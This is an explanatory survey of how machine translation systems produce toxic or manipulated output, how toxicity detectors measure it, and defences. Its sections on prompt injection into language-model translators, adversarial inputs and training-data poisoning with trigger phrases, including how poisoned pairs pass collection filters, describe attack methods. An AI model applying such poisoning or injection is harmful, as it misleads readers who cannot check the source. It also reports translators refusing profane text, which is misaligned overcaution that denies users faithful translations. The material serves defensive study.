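# Defences against toxic and manipulated output in machine translation, and how well they hold

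## How translation systems come to produce toxic or manipulated text

Machine translation is the automatic conversion of text or speech from one language into another. The earliest systems used dictionaries and grammar rules written by hand for each pair of languages. Statistical systems, which learned from large collections of existing translations, followed in the late 1980s and early 1990s, and neural networks then replaced them (Gain, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, *Bridging the Linguistic Divide*, 2025). Many of the people who now read machine-translated reviews, messages and news every day cannot read the original.

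A translation system sometimes outputs an insult or a claim that the author did not write. These errors are serious because a reader who does not know the source language is unlikely to notice them. Some arise accidentally from training, while others are caused by an attacker who alters the source text, writes instructions into it, or plants examples in the system's training data. How easily each of these happens depends on which of two main designs the system uses to produce a sentence.

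### Two kinds of system

An encoder-decoder translation model is a neural network whose makers train it only to turn sentences in one language into sentences in another. It handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The encoder converts the source sentence into lists of numbers that represent each token in its context. The decoder then writes the translation one token at a time. At each step it computes

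p(next token | source sentence, tokens already written)

for every token in its vocabulary. Taking the likeliest token each time can lead into a dead end, so most systems use beam search, which keeps several candidate word sequences at each step and returns the best. García Gilabert, Escolano and Costa-jussà (2023), in *ReSeTOX*, kept five.

An encoder-decoder translation model such as mBART-50 takes no instructions beyond the choice of languages, so it translates a command in the source text like any other sentence. In *Scaling Behavior of Machine Translation with Large Language Models under Prompt Injection*, Sun and Miceli-Barone (2024) used mBART-50 to translate 817 English questions into four other languages because it has no tendency to answer questions.

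A language-model translator is a general-purpose large language model that translates because a prompt, or further training, tells it to. The prompt that Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues at Meta used in *Omnilingual MT* (2026) to test other developers' models is typical. It names the two languages, asks for the translation and no comments, gives the source text, and ends with the name of the target language and a colon, after which the model continues. What the model computes is therefore

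p(next token | instruction + source text + tokens already written)

with the operator's instruction and a stranger's text in one string.

A translation system built on a language model can receive the operator's instructions and the source text joined in one prompt. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) explain in *ASIDE* that a conventional language model represents a token by the same list of numbers wherever it appears. The word "ignore" therefore enters the model in the same form whether it comes from the operator or from a restaurant review, and the model has to infer from context which words to obey and which to process. Operators can put markers around the source text and explain them in the prompt, but when Zverev and colleagues gave their baseline models both aids, instructions hidden in the data still succeeded in about 15% of attempts on two tests and about 45% on two others.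 Those were fairly small open models without safety training, so the figures describe the basic design better than a hardened commercial product. But the UK's National Cyber Security Centre makes the same point about current models in general in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (December 2025), which says that nothing inside a prompt enforces a boundary between instructions and data.

Language models have no separate channel for commands, a problem they share with the old telephone network. That network carried its control signals on the same line as the voices, so a caller could whistle commands to the switch. A redesign in the 1980s fixed this by moving the commands to a separate channel, according to Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024).

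The missing boundary causes errors even without an attack. Sun and Miceli-Barone asked models of the GPT-3 and Llama 2 generation to translate ordinary questions, and counted an output as a translation if it ended in a question mark. About 27% of the outputs from English questions failed this crude test, apparently mostly because the model had answered the question instead of translating it. For questions in German, French, Romanian and Russian, under 10% failed.

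A language model may still follow instructions after it has been specialised for translation. Alastruey and colleagues fine-tuned theirs partly to restore this ability, and general conversational instructions made up 42% of the base data for that stage, compared with 25% for translation. The same release included an encoder-decoder model that they trained without any instructions. Both designs are in current use, so a defender may have to protect either.

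### Which outputs are errors

Toxicity here means profanity, or language that may incite hate, violence or abuse against a person or group. Alastruey and colleagues use nearly the same definition. They distinguish added toxicity, which appears only in the translation, from deleted toxicity, which is in the source text but is left out or softened in the translation. Since the source and the translation can each be toxic or not, there are four possible cases.

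| Source text | Translation | Verdict | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not toxic | Not toxic | No toxicity error | A weather report stays a weather report |
| Not toxic | Toxic | Error: added toxicity | A word for "gangly" becomes an insult |
| Toxic | Not toxic | Error: deleted toxicity | A threat becomes a polite request |
| Toxic | Toxic | Correct, if meaning and force match | An insult in a novel stays an insult |

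A translator's job is to convey what the source says, including offensive words, which a court, a moderator or the target of a threat needs most of all. The NLLB Team, which built Meta's earlier system for 200 languages, argues in *No Language Left Behind* (2022) that a machine should stay faithful to its input, as a human translator does. One of the team's examples is a German sentence that tells people not to joke about the Holocaust or the Nazis. The English translation has to contain the word "Nazis", although the team counts it as a toxic item.

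Deleted toxicity has become more visible with language-model translators, because safety training teaches them to decline offensive requests. Vasileva and Sim (2026), in *Fabricator or dynamic translator?*, show a model responding to a user's sweary complaint about a file that would not open. The model apologised and offered to translate something more polite. In the experiments of *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B refused up to 8% of requests on two sets of user-written text. It refused more often when the researchers added guidelines, probably because these told it to preserve profanity. Further training on translation helps. In *Translate, then Detect* (2025), which uses translation as a first step in finding toxic posts, a model with such training refused less often in every language tested.

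Which error is worse depends on the reader. Alastruey and colleagues write that in their experience users mind added toxicity more, and García Gilabert and colleagues argue that it reduces trust in a system more. These are developers' judgements about the general public, and a moderator who screens translated threats would probably rank the two errors the other way round.

The table also doesn't show when a polite translation is false. Vasileva and Sim describe an English sentence about "its nuclear and ballistic missile program" whose Dutch translation added the name of North Korea. Nobody attacked that system, and the addition may have been a good guess. But an attacker who wanted to change a price, add a false accusation or reverse a medical instruction would be aiming for the same cell of the table. Such text is manipulated output, meaning output in which an attacker's chosen content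 replaces the meaning of the source text, and a toxicity detector isn't designed to flag it.

### How toxicity gets in by accident

The simplest cause is that a system translates a particular source word as a toxic one. In *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale*, Costa-jussà, Smith and colleagues (2022) found that "gangly" was translated into Catalan as a strong insult. The NLLB Team gives the example of a Northern Kurdish sentence about a dinosaur's claw, in which the English translation names a sexual organ instead of the claw.

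In hallucination, by contrast, the toxic words correspond to nothing in the source. A Wolof sentence about biological clocks came out in English as an abusive remark about self-absorbed people. This can happen because the decoder predicts each new token from both the source sentence and the tokens already written. If the written tokens have too much influence, the output remains fluent but no longer reflects the source. The NLLB Team measured this with ALTI+, which estimates how much of each output word's probability came from the source. The source contributed 35% for the insult in the Wolof example, 68% for the mistranslated claw, and 77% for the correctly translated "Nazis".

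Those are hand-picked examples, and the pattern is much weaker at scale. Costa-jussà and colleagues translated about 473,000 English sentences into 164 languages and found added toxicity in up to 5% of the translations, depending on the language. They treated a source contribution under 40% as a sign of hallucination. Among the words that described people, 54% of the toxic translations and 45% of the harmless ones fell below that threshold. Wrong word choice and hallucination both clearly occur, but source contribution is weak evidence of which one produced a particular word.

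Toxic and manipulated translations often stem from faults in the training data. A translation model learns from millions of sentence pairs, most of which software has matched from websites, subtitles and similar sources. When the NLLB Team examined a sample of pairs with toxicity on only one side, a large proportion turned out to be mismatched, usually because the other side left out the toxic part. A model trained on such pairs learns that a harmless sentence can have an abusive translation.

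*Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (Guerreiro and colleagues, 2023) studied a family of encoder-decoder models and found toxic hallucinations almost only in translations from English into languages with little training data. The same toxic phrases appeared across models and in translations of unrelated sentences. The researchers searched Common Crawl, the web archive behind the training data, and found reference translations that matched the hallucinations exactly. Making the model larger did not reliably help, and a smaller model trained to imitate a larger one reproduced its toxic outputs.

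Language-model translators go wrong in other ways. Guerreiro and colleagues noticed in 2023 that ChatGPT tended to answer in the wrong language, add text or fail to translate. In outputs from newer systems, Vasileva and Sim found refusals, chatty prefaces, comments on the translation, and additions of a word or two that fit the context. These small additions are the hardest to detect because they read as well as the rest of the sentence.

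### Three attackers

It helps to classify attackers by what they control, because that determines whom they can hurt.

The user who types the input controls all of it. With an encoder-decoder model, they can look for adversarial input, which is text or speech deliberately altered to make the system mistranslate it. A language-model translator is also open to prompt injection, in which the model follows instructions placed in the text instead of translating them. Sun and Miceli-Barone had this kind of user in mind when they added a request for an answer before each question. The user knows what they typed, so the strange result on their screen deceives nobody. It may still harm the operator if the model reveals confidential parts of its prompt or if people use the translation service as a free chatbot. Embarrassing screenshots can also circulate, though someone willing to fake one could edit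 an image without manipulating the system.

A third party can write text that someone else will translate, such as a product page, an email, a review or a forum post. The techniques are the same as when users manipulate their own translations, and security researchers call the version that uses instructions indirect prompt injection. The victim is the reader, who did not write the text, usually cannot read it, and takes the output for what the author said. A seller could make a translated page promise a guarantee that the original does not offer. A translated post could appear to accuse a named person of a crime, making that person a victim too. One such text can reach everybody who translates it, and the attacker needs no access to the translation system. Third-party attacks therefore matter more than those in which users deceive only themselves, even if the two look identical in a laboratory.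 Where a chat service translates messages automatically, the person typing is a third party to everyone else in the conversation.

A third party can also manipulate a translation without using instructions. Guerreiro and colleagues found that minimal changes to a source sentence could cause large drops in translation quality. An encoder-decoder model, which is immune to instructions in the source text, therefore gives no general protection against manipulation.

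An attacker who contributes training data acts earlier, through data poisoning, which means planting examples that make the trained model misbehave as the attacker wants. The attacker could do this by publishing web pages that appear to be translations of each other. The toxic phrases that passed from Common Crawl into finished models show that this route exists, whether or not anyone intended to use it, and researchers have since used it deliberately in poisoning experiments. Poisoning exposes everyone who uses the model, along with any person or group the planted text maligns. To avoid notice, the attacker may prefer a backdoor, which is behaviour learned from poisoned data that appears only when a chosen word or phrase, the trigger, is present. The same attacker can supply the trigger later, acting as a third party, or an innocent writer can supply it if it is a common name.

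### What the attacker knows, and where a defender can act

Any of these people may also be an adaptive attacker, one who knows the defence and designs the attack to get past it. They can learn how the defence works from a published paper, a copy of the model, or trial and error on a public website. For example, the NLLB Team published lists of toxic terms for 200 languages and acknowledged that others could use them to attack toxicity classifiers. It also noted that speakers already dodge censorship with metaphors, innuendo and the names of animals. An attacker who knows that a filter looks for listed words will choose an insult made of ordinary words. A filter that catches every example in a fixed test set may therefore catch very little once people know how it works.

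A defender can act at five points.

1. Data: remove sentence pairs that are toxic on one side only, and examples that look planted. This addresses accidents and poisoning, but cannot stop an instruction that arrives after training.
2. Training: teach a language model to translate instructions as ordinary text, or change the model so that instructions and data have different representations from the start, as Zverev and colleagues propose.
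3. Input: repair or reject altered and nonsensical text before the model translates it.
4. Prompt: word the operator's instruction carefully, mark off the source text, and check that text for injected instructions. Encoder-decoder models have no prompt to defend.
5. Output: compare the translation with the source, then block it, flag it or generate it again.

A company that rents a model from someone else usually controls only the input, the prompt and the output. Filtering the output is appealing because every bad translation appears there, whatever caused it. The drawback is over-refusal, which means blocking or refusing text that the system would have translated correctly.

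## Measuring added toxicity and successful attacks

To measure added toxicity, an evaluator runs a toxicity detector on each source sentence and its translation, then counts the translations in which the detector finds toxicity that it did not find in the source. The comparison is necessary because a faithful translation of an insult is also toxic. The result, expressed as a percentage of translations, depends heavily on the counting rule, the detector and the choice of test sentences.

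### Counting what is new

The simplest approach is to start from harmless sentences, so that any toxicity in the output must be new. *MT-LENS* (García Gilabert, Escolano and colleagues, 2024) presents an evaluation toolkit that works this way. The toolkit filters the source sentences with one detector and runs three on the translations. For each flagged translation, it computes COMET-KIWI, which estimates how faithful the translation is without comparing it to a human one. A very low score suggests hallucination.

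Because source text can itself be toxic, Tan, Hansanti and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Massive Multilingual Holistic Bias*, compared each machine translation with both the source and a human reference translation. When they used word lists, they counted a translation only if it contained more offensive words than the source and more than the reference. Comparing with the reference helps avoid false positives when the normal word for something in the target language is on the list. When they used a classifier that scores each sentence from 0 to 1, they set the toxicity threshold at 0.9 for the machine translation but 0.5 for the reference. On the same translations, the highest rates of added toxicity were 1.7% with the word lists and 2.3% with the classifier.

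Alastruey and colleagues measure a difference in degree. Their detector gives each sentence a raw score z, which rises with the probability that the sentence is toxic. Harmless text scores higher in some languages than in others, so they first subtract μ, the average score of harmless sentences in that language:

Δ = (z of translation − μ of target language) − (z of source − μ of source language)

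They flag a translation if Δ exceeds a threshold and the detector gives the translation more than a 20% probability of being toxic. They set the threshold so that about 5% of harmless sentence pairs would exceed it. This method can catch a translation that turns a mild insult into a vicious one, which a yes-or-no comparison would miss.

### From word lists to classifiers

ETOX, the oldest of the three main multilingual detectors, uses the NLLB Team's lists of toxic words in 200 languages. Translators produced most of the lists from an English original. The lists cover profanity, common insults, hate speech, pornographic terms and some words for body parts. ETOX flags a sentence if it contains a listed entry with a space, a punctuation mark or the edge of the sentence on each side. This rule stops it from flagging innocent words that contain an offensive one, but the rule fails in languages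 such as Thai and Khmer, which don't put spaces between words. The method's great advantage is that anyone can see which word caused a flag and correct the list.

In *MuTox*, Costa-jussà, Coria Meglioli and colleagues (2024) tested ETOX on transcribed, human-labelled speech in 30 languages. On average, it flagged about 35% of the toxic sentences (its recall), and 17% of its flags were correct (its precision). It found more than 80% of the profanity but did poorly on hate speech and violent language, and it found nothing in Mandarin or Urdu. Mild English insults such as "stupid" caused many of the false alarms. Speech-recognition software had produced the transcripts, so some of these errors may come from transcription rather than from ETOX's lists.

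The same team's detector, MuTox, uses an existing encoder called SONAR to convert a sentence into a list of 1,024 numbers. A small neural network then converts those numbers into a toxicity score. SONAR gives sentences with the same meaning similar numbers in any language, so a network trained on English and Spanish examples can also score Turkish. For the training data, annotators labelled 20,000 utterances in each of English and Spanish, and 4,000 in each of 28 other languages. Their guidelines covered veiled threats that contain no words from a toxicity list, such as a remark that it would be a shame if something happened to the listener's family.

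A classifier of this kind needs a threshold above which a sentence counts as toxic. Lowering the threshold catches more toxic sentences but also flags more harmless ones. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of toxic sentences caught against the share of harmless sentences flagged at every threshold. The area under the curve, called the ROC AUC, equals the probability that a randomly chosen toxic sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect classifier gives 1.

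OmniTOX, which Alastruey and colleagues released in March 2026, keeps MuTox's design but replaces SONAR with OmniSONAR, an encoder for 1,600 languages. Its mean ROC AUC across 30 test languages is 0.86, compared with 0.80 for MuTox. This means a toxic sentence still scores lower than a harmless one in about one pair out of seven. The new encoder accounts for about 90% of the improvement. A version trained only on English and Spanish examples reached 0.82, which is some evidence that the detector will work in languages without toxicity training data.

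That evidence is limited for most of the 1,600 languages, as Alastruey and colleagues acknowledge. They could test only the 30 languages with labelled data, and even among these the score ranged from 0.66 to 0.97. English and Spanish also make up about 40% of the training examples, which may bias the detector towards Western ideas of what is offensive.

### What the detectors miss

*A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen, 2026) describes several weaknesses that persist across detectors, including limited use of context. ETOX can't determine whether an ambiguous word is offensive in a particular sentence. OmniTOX analyses whole sentences, but only one at a time, so it may miss a reply that is abusive only in light of the previous message.

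Unusual spelling can also cause detectors to miss toxicity. A single changed letter prevents an exact match with a word list. Classifiers can fail too, because most encoders split text into familiar pieces of words, and a misspelled or disguised insult splits into different pieces from the normal spelling. Some newer detectors avoid this by reading individual characters or bytes. Many bilingual people mix languages or scripts, and such text causes similar problems and is rare in training data.

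Toxicity detectors flag harmless dialect expressions, including slurs that a community has reclaimed, and miss slang from languages with little data. Sarcasm, condescension and other implied abuse are hard to identify even for human annotators, who often disagree. Many datasets reduce their disagreement to a single label, so a detector trained on them does not learn which cases were disputed.

These gaps lower the count of toxic translations and can also create false cases of added toxicity. If a user misspells an insult and the system translates it correctly, with standard spelling, a detector may miss the insult in the source but find it in the translation. The translation is then wrongly counted as adding toxicity. This error is especially likely in measurements on informal text.

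Two common workarounds also have problems. One is to translate everything into English, where detectors work best, but the second translation may add or hide toxicity. The other is to use a large language model as the detector. Dan and colleagues report that these models generalise well to new kinds of text, but that their confidence is poorly calibrated and their judgements often don't fit local norms.

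Detectors often disagree because they have different blind spots. In the MuTox experiments, the correlation between ETOX and the version of MuTox that reads transcripts was only 0.12, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Rates from different detectors therefore can't be compared directly.

### The HolisticBias study

The largest study of added toxicity, from 2022, used ETOX. Ordinary test sentences rarely cause the problem, so Costa-jussà and colleagues used HolisticBias, a set of 472,991 English sentences about people. A sentence typically combines a template, a noun and one of nearly 600 descriptors, as in "I am a disabled parent." The descriptors belong to 13 categories, such as religion, ability and sexual orientation. ETOX found no toxic words in the English sentences, so any word it flagged in a translation was new.

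The team translated the whole set into 164 languages with an NLLB model. Rates of added toxicity ranged from 0% to 5% across languages, but the upper limit is partly artificial because the team had excluded languages with higher rates, judging their word lists to be faulty. Luo, Tswana, Yoruba, Southwestern Dinka, Indonesian and Tok Pisin exceeded 2%, while all but 13 languages stayed below 1%. The worst-affected languages tended to have little training data. However, the quality of translation into a language, measured on a separate test set, had almost no correlation with its toxicity rate (−0.06), so developers can't infer from a good quality score that a system rarely adds toxicity.

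Nonsense descriptors had the highest rate of any category, at 3.0%, followed by sexual orientation (1.5%), gender and sex (0.7%), and ability (0.4%). In about three-quarters of the flagged sentences, the toxic word corresponded to the descriptor, the word that described the person. Templates that expressed love or hate produced more toxicity than neutral ones.

Native speakers then read every flagged sentence in eight of the output languages.

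| Output language | Flagged sentences | Share of flags that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Kinyarwanda | 5,264 | 5.9% |
| Basque | 4,802 | 0.9% |
| Spanish | 1,827 | 0% |
| Western Persian | 1,192 | 35.8% |
| French | 898 | 0.1% |
| Catalan | 158 | 0% |
| Chinese (Simplified) | 49 | 59.2% |
| Chinese (Traditional) | 0 | Not applicable |

For most of these languages, the check confirms that the added toxicity was real, but it is much less informative about what ETOX missed. The native speakers also read between 255 and 280 unflagged sentences per language and found errors in at most 2.9% of them. But the team had told them to count only missing forms of words already on the list, such as plurals, and to ignore anything else they found offensive.

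The study also looked for causes of added toxicity. Source contribution differed significantly between toxic and harmless translations of the descriptors in 84% of the languages, but the average difference was tiny (40.1% for toxic words and 40.7% for the others). Combining low source contribution with instability, meaning that the model translated the same descriptor differently when the noun changed, gave a stronger signal. Translations with both properties were toxic 0.60% of the time, twice the overall rate of 0.30%. Flagging all of them would catch 22% of the toxic translations, but over 99% of the flags would be wrong. The team therefore recommends using the signal to explain toxicity, not to detect it.

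### Rates for newer systems

Alastruey and colleagues applied their counting rule to four systems in 2026. They used OmniTOX and BOUQuET, a collection of harmless, professionally written sentences, in 207 languages.

| System | Design | Flagged when translating into English | Flagged when translating out of English |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB-200-3B | Encoder-decoder | 1.10% | 0.07% |
| OMT-NLLB | Encoder-decoder | 0.69% | 0.04% |
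| OMT-LLaMA | Language model | 0.52% | 0.06% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Language model | 0.25% | 0.06% |

Alastruey and colleagues conclude that none of the four systems adds a meaningful amount of toxicity. That is plausible for everyday text, but the evaluation was entirely automatic, so the table shows how often OmniTOX flagged a translation, which may differ from how often translations were abusive. They also caution that BOUQuET may lack the kind of sentence that triggers added toxicity, and suggest the collection by Tan and colleagues as a better test. None of the four is a leading commercial model.

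These rates aren't comparable with the HolisticBias results, where ETOX flagged more than 2% of the translations from English into each of six languages. Here, an NLLB model of about the same size averages 0.07% when translating from English. The gap is probably due more to the detectors and test sentences than to the models.

### Why most flags can be false alarms

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when real cases are rare. As an invented example, suppose a service makes a million translations, of which 1,000 contain added toxicity. Its detector catches 90% of those (its recall) and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless translations (its false-positive rate).

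| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added toxicity | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| No added toxicity | 19,980 | 979,020 | 999,000 |
| Total | 20,880 | 979,120 | 1,000,000 |

Only 900 of the 20,880 flags are correct, or about 4%. In general, if π is the share of translations with added toxicity, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, then

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

The second term in the denominator dominates when π is small. In this example, a filter that blocked every flagged translation would block 22 harmless ones for each abusive one. For half the flags to be correct, the detector would need a false-positive rate of about 0.09%, more than 20 times lower.

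Detectors look much better on the datasets researchers use to test them, because these contain far more toxicity than normal text. About 17% of the English test utterances in MuTox are toxic, and at that share the same hypothetical detector would be right about 90% of the time. ROC AUC doesn't reflect this difference, since it compares toxic with harmless sentences regardless of how common each is.

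In the HolisticBias study, 35.8% of the flags on Persian translations were wrong. Costa-jussà and colleagues call this a false-positive rate, but that term usually means the share of harmless translations that were wrongly flagged, which was only about 0.09% (427 translations). When the team repeated the human check on FLORES-200, a standard set of formal sentences, native speakers confirmed only four toxic translations in Kinyarwanda, one in Simplified Chinese and none in the other languages. Flags on such text may therefore be mostly errors.

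The raw flagging rate in the invented example is 2.1%, about 20 times the true rate of 0.1%. An evaluator who knows r and f can correct for this:

estimated true rate = (flagging rate − f) / (r − f)

But when toxicity is rare, the correction is extremely sensitive to the assumed false-positive rate. Assuming a rate of 2.1% instead of 2.0% would make the estimate negative. False-positive rates vary by language and type of text, so few evaluators can know them that precisely.

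Having people read a random sample of the flags is more reliable. In the example, a sample of 500 flags would contain about 22 real cases, enough for a rough estimate of precision. Recall is much harder to check. The 100 missed cases lie among 979,120 unflagged translations, so a reader would have to go through nearly 10,000 of them on average to find one. In practice, evaluators have to either sample where errors are likely, as Costa-jussà and colleagues did with the most error-prone templates, or insert known toxic examples and count how many the detector finds.

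### Attack success rate

For deliberate manipulation, the usual measure is the attack success rate:

attack success rate = attempts that produced the output the attacker wanted / all attempts

If a tester submits 200 altered product descriptions and 30 of the translations show the attacker's false price, the attack success rate is 15%. That rate means little unless the tester defines success precisely, whether as the exact false price, any wrong price, or any bad translation. Counting every bad translation would credit the attacker with ordinary errors, so the tester should also translate the unaltered descriptions to see how often the same result appears without an attack.

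The automatic check for success can also fail. Sun and Miceli-Barone's question-mark test, for example, would not detect a changed name or number in a translated question. If an attack is meant to produce a specific falsehood, the tester has to look for that falsehood and, ideally, have someone who reads both languages check a sample.

An average toxicity rate is a poor guide to what an attacker can obtain, because attackers select inputs for their effect and the average covers inputs that nobody selected that way. The HolisticBias results show how large the difference can be, even without an attacker. ETOX flagged about 0.2% of all the French translations and 1.1% of the Kinyarwanda ones. But in the roughly 780 sentences containing the word "queer", the model mistranslated it as something toxic 218 times in French and 374 times in Kinyarwanda. Someone who had noticed this could have obtained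 a toxic translation about 28% of the time in French and 48% in Kinyarwanda, just by using an ordinary word. An attacker who also tried different sentences and kept the ones that worked would have succeeded more often.

An attacker who finds such a sentence can reuse it, because standard beam search involves no randomness and the same system will normally give every reader the same translation of the same text. A failure that affects one sentence in a million has a negligible effect on an average, but it can reach 100,000 readers if the attacker puts that sentence on a page they translate. Average quality scores such as BLEU, which counts word overlap with a reference translation, can hide hijacked translations in the same way.

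Politely worded falsehoods don't raise the toxicity rate, so a system could have a low toxicity rate and a high attack success rate, or the reverse.

Some measures from language model research come closer to the attacker's point of view. Expected maximum toxicity, which Dan and colleagues list among the common metrics, takes the highest toxicity score from several outputs for each prompt and averages these maximums over all prompts. This accounts for repeated tries, but the prompts are fixed and don't adapt to the system. The survey also cites evidence that chat models give unsafe answers more often in languages with little data, and that tests limited to single English messages substantially underestimate the risk. Those results concern chatbots and may not fully apply to translation, but they are a good reason to report attack success separately for each language pair.

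A tester who sees no successes in 100 independent attempts can be about 95% confident that the true success rate for attempts of that kind is below 3%. An attacker who can make hundreds of attempts may still succeed at a rate that low, and the 3% limit doesn't apply to kinds of attack that the tester didn't try.

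## Removing toxic mismatches and poisoned examples from training data

A translation model trained on sentence pairs whose two sides differ in meaning can learn to add abuse or falsehoods. Deleting those pairs before training is the earliest defence, and it doesn't slow the system down in use. But they are hard to find among millions or billions of pairs. Accidental mismatches are often crude, but an attacker can plant a few dozen that look like careful translations.

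### Pairs that are toxic on one side

The filter in *No Language Left Behind* uses the word lists behind ETOX and works in three steps.

1. Count the different listed items on each side of the pair. A repeated swear word counts once.
2. Take the difference between the two counts, ignoring which side has more.
3. Discard the pair if the difference is two or more.

The filter removes a pair of subtitles if one has two swear words and the other is harmless. This includes pairs in which only the source is toxic, because they would teach the model to delete toxicity. The filter keeps pairs with two swear words on each side, because a model needs such examples to learn how to translate abuse.

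The NLLB Team kept training pairs with one listed item on one side and none on the other because single matches are often false alarms. In a collection of English comments with human toxicity labels, 63% of the comments with at least one listed item were toxic, compared with 88% of those with two or more. But requiring two items reduced the share of toxic comments found from 71% to 20%. When the team machine-translated the comments into other languages and repeated the test, the two-item rule found about 3% of the toxic comments on average.

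The team then trained translation models on the unfiltered and filtered data. chrF++ is an automatic quality score that compares a translation's characters and words with those of a reference translation.

| From English into | Training pairs (millions) | Toxic items in output | Quality (chrF++) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samoan | 7.3 → 3.8 | 33 → 22 | 48.7 → 49.4 |
| Southern Sotho | 10.2 → 6.2 | 9 → 6 | 44.4 → 44.4 |
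| Twi | 7.1 → 2.9 | 138 → 136 | 35.7 → 36.7 |
| Umbundu | 1.2 → 0.8 | 1 → 0 | 13.1 → 23.3 |
| Venetian | 8.1 → 3.8 | 14 → 22 | 37.7 → 40.6 |

Quality held steady or improved, but the total number of toxic items fell by only about 5%, from 195 to 186. In the opposite directions, into English, it fell from 13 to 11. These results don't isolate the effect of the toxicity filter, because it ran alongside others that removed duplicates, sentences in the wrong language, and pairs with very different lengths or dissimilar meanings. Those other filters probably account for most of the lost data and the gain in quality.

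Costa-jussà and colleagues tested the toxicity filter separately. For each of eight output languages, they trained small models on four versions of the data: unfiltered, without pairs whose two sides differed by two or more toxic items, without pairs whose sides differed by even one, and without any toxic items on either side. They then measured toxicity in the output with ETOX.

| From English into | No filter | Differences of two or more removed | All differences removed | All toxicity removed |
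|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 1,167 | 1,373 | 129 | 14 |
| Catalan | 1,910 | 1,483 | 360 | 0 |
| Chinese (Simplified) | 101 | 14 | 1 | 0 |
| Chinese (Traditional) | 17 | 22 | 0 | 0 |
| French | 7,168 | 6,071 | 966 | 1,182 |
| Kinyarwanda | 3,697 | 3,029 | 70 | 55 |
| Spanish | 2,320 | 1,171 | 247 | 0 |
| Western Persian | 700 | 844 | 80 | 53 |

The unfiltered French model scored much lower on quality than the three filtered ones (46 compared with about 63), so something probably went wrong in its training. Across the other seven languages, removing every pair with a difference cut the count by 91%. The two-item rule, which the NLLB Team adopted, cut it by only 20%, and the count rose in three languages. The stricter rule changed quality by at most half a point in any of the seven. On this evidence, tolerating single mismatches loses most of the reduction for very little gain in quality.

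The test is partly circular because it counts toxic outputs using the same word lists that were used to remove training pairs. The result shows that the models mostly stopped producing listed words, but not whether they also produced less abuse made of ordinary words.

Removing all toxicity from the training data gives even better results in the table, but it leaves the model few or no examples of how to translate an insult. The NLLB Team rejected this option for that reason, arguing that it would prevent correct translation of toxic words even in harmless uses. The quality scores wouldn't show the damage because they come from FLORES-200, whose final test portion contains only three toxic items, and neither study measured toxicity deleted in translation.

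Developers have continued to use the filter. The speech translation system in *Seamless* (2023) combines it with a check on the output at translation time.

### Poisoned translations

False translations planted in training data need not contain swear words. In *A Targeted Attack on Black-Box Neural Machine Translation with Parallel Data Poisoning*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2021) made small changes to the English side of genuine German–English sentence pairs. In one experiment, German sentences about helping refugees were paired with English translations about stopping them. In another, the English described immigrants as illegal where the German did not. The German phrase acts as the trigger, so a model that learns the false translation will produce it for anyone who uses that phrase.

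Developers already use software that collects sentence pairs from the web and rejects poor ones. To test whether it would stop poisoned pairs, Xu and colleagues put 144 altered pairs into downloaded copies of bilingual news pages and ran Bitextor, a widely used collection tool, with a strict quality threshold. Bitextor accepted 35% of the altered pairs and 42% of the unaltered originals. Such a filter estimates whether two sentences translate each other, and a pair with one wrong word still looks like a good translation. Tightening the threshold would therefore remove much sound data along with the poisoned pairs.

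The researchers first trained models on about 197,000 pairs of talk transcripts, after removing all correct translations of the trigger. When they added 32 poisoned pairs, the attack succeeded at least 65% of the time for both phrases. They counted a success only when the model produced the exact false translation.

Correct examples of the trigger made the attack harder. With 16 of them in the training data, the attacker needed about twice as many poisoned pairs to reach an 80% success rate on the immigrant example. This suggests defending a system by adding verified translations of names and phrases that an attacker is likely to choose. However, defenders would have to guess the target and check the added translations.

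For a more realistic test, the team retrained the system that won a major German-to-English translation competition in 2019. Its 29.6 million training pairs included 6,356 correct examples of the word for "immigrant".

| Poisoned pairs added | Attack success rate | Quality (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not applicable | 40.7 |
| 512 | 0.9% | 40.4 |
| 1,024 | 15.6% | 40.7 |
| 2,048 | 53.0% | 40.8 |
| 4,096 | 87.3% | 40.8 |
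| 8,192 | 96.4% | 40.6 |

About 2,000 poisoned pairs, or 0.007% of the data, were enough for the attack to succeed half the time. The average quality score did not reveal the attack. In the smaller experiments, poisoning even improved BLEU on sentences about immigrants, because most words in the poisoned pairs were correct and relevant. A developer who used BLEU to compare data sources might trust the poisoned source more.

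The most promising defence was to fine-tune the model on clean data after it had learned the false translation. Xu and colleagues used about 361,000 clean pairs, plus varying numbers of correct examples of the trigger, and the attack's average success rate then never exceeded 3%. That result is partly misleading, because when the clean data contained four or fewer correct examples, the model often failed to produce the word "immigrant" at all and so couldn't produce the full false phrase. Clean fine-tuning seems to work properly only if the clean data covers the trigger.

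Fine-tuning a clean model on poisoned data had the opposite result. With only 32 poisoned pairs in the fine-tuning data, the competition-winning system produced the false translation nearly 80% of the time. The data used last therefore deserves the closest inspection. It is also usually the smallest dataset, so it is easier to check by hand.

### Poison through back-translation

Poison can also enter through text in a single language. Many developers have far more text in the target language than they have translations, and they use back-translation to turn it into training pairs.

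1. Collect ordinary English text.
2. Translate it into German with a reverse model, meaning one that translates from English to German.
3. Pair each machine-made German sentence with its English original.
4. Train the German-to-English model on these pairs together with genuine translations.

In back-translated data, the English side is natural text, so the model learns to write fluent English even if the machine-generated German is imperfect. This also means an attacker who publishes English text can influence the system without writing any German. The NLLB Team used neural models to generate back-translated data for 261 translation directions, mostly to help languages with few translations.

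Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) studied this route in *Putting words into the system's mouth* by inserting an unwanted word next to a chosen name or noun in English sentences, such as an insulting adjective before "Albert Einstein". The reverse model usually translates the adjective too, so the resulting pair is a faithful translation of an insulting sentence. It mainly teaches the model trained on it to translate that insult when it occurs.

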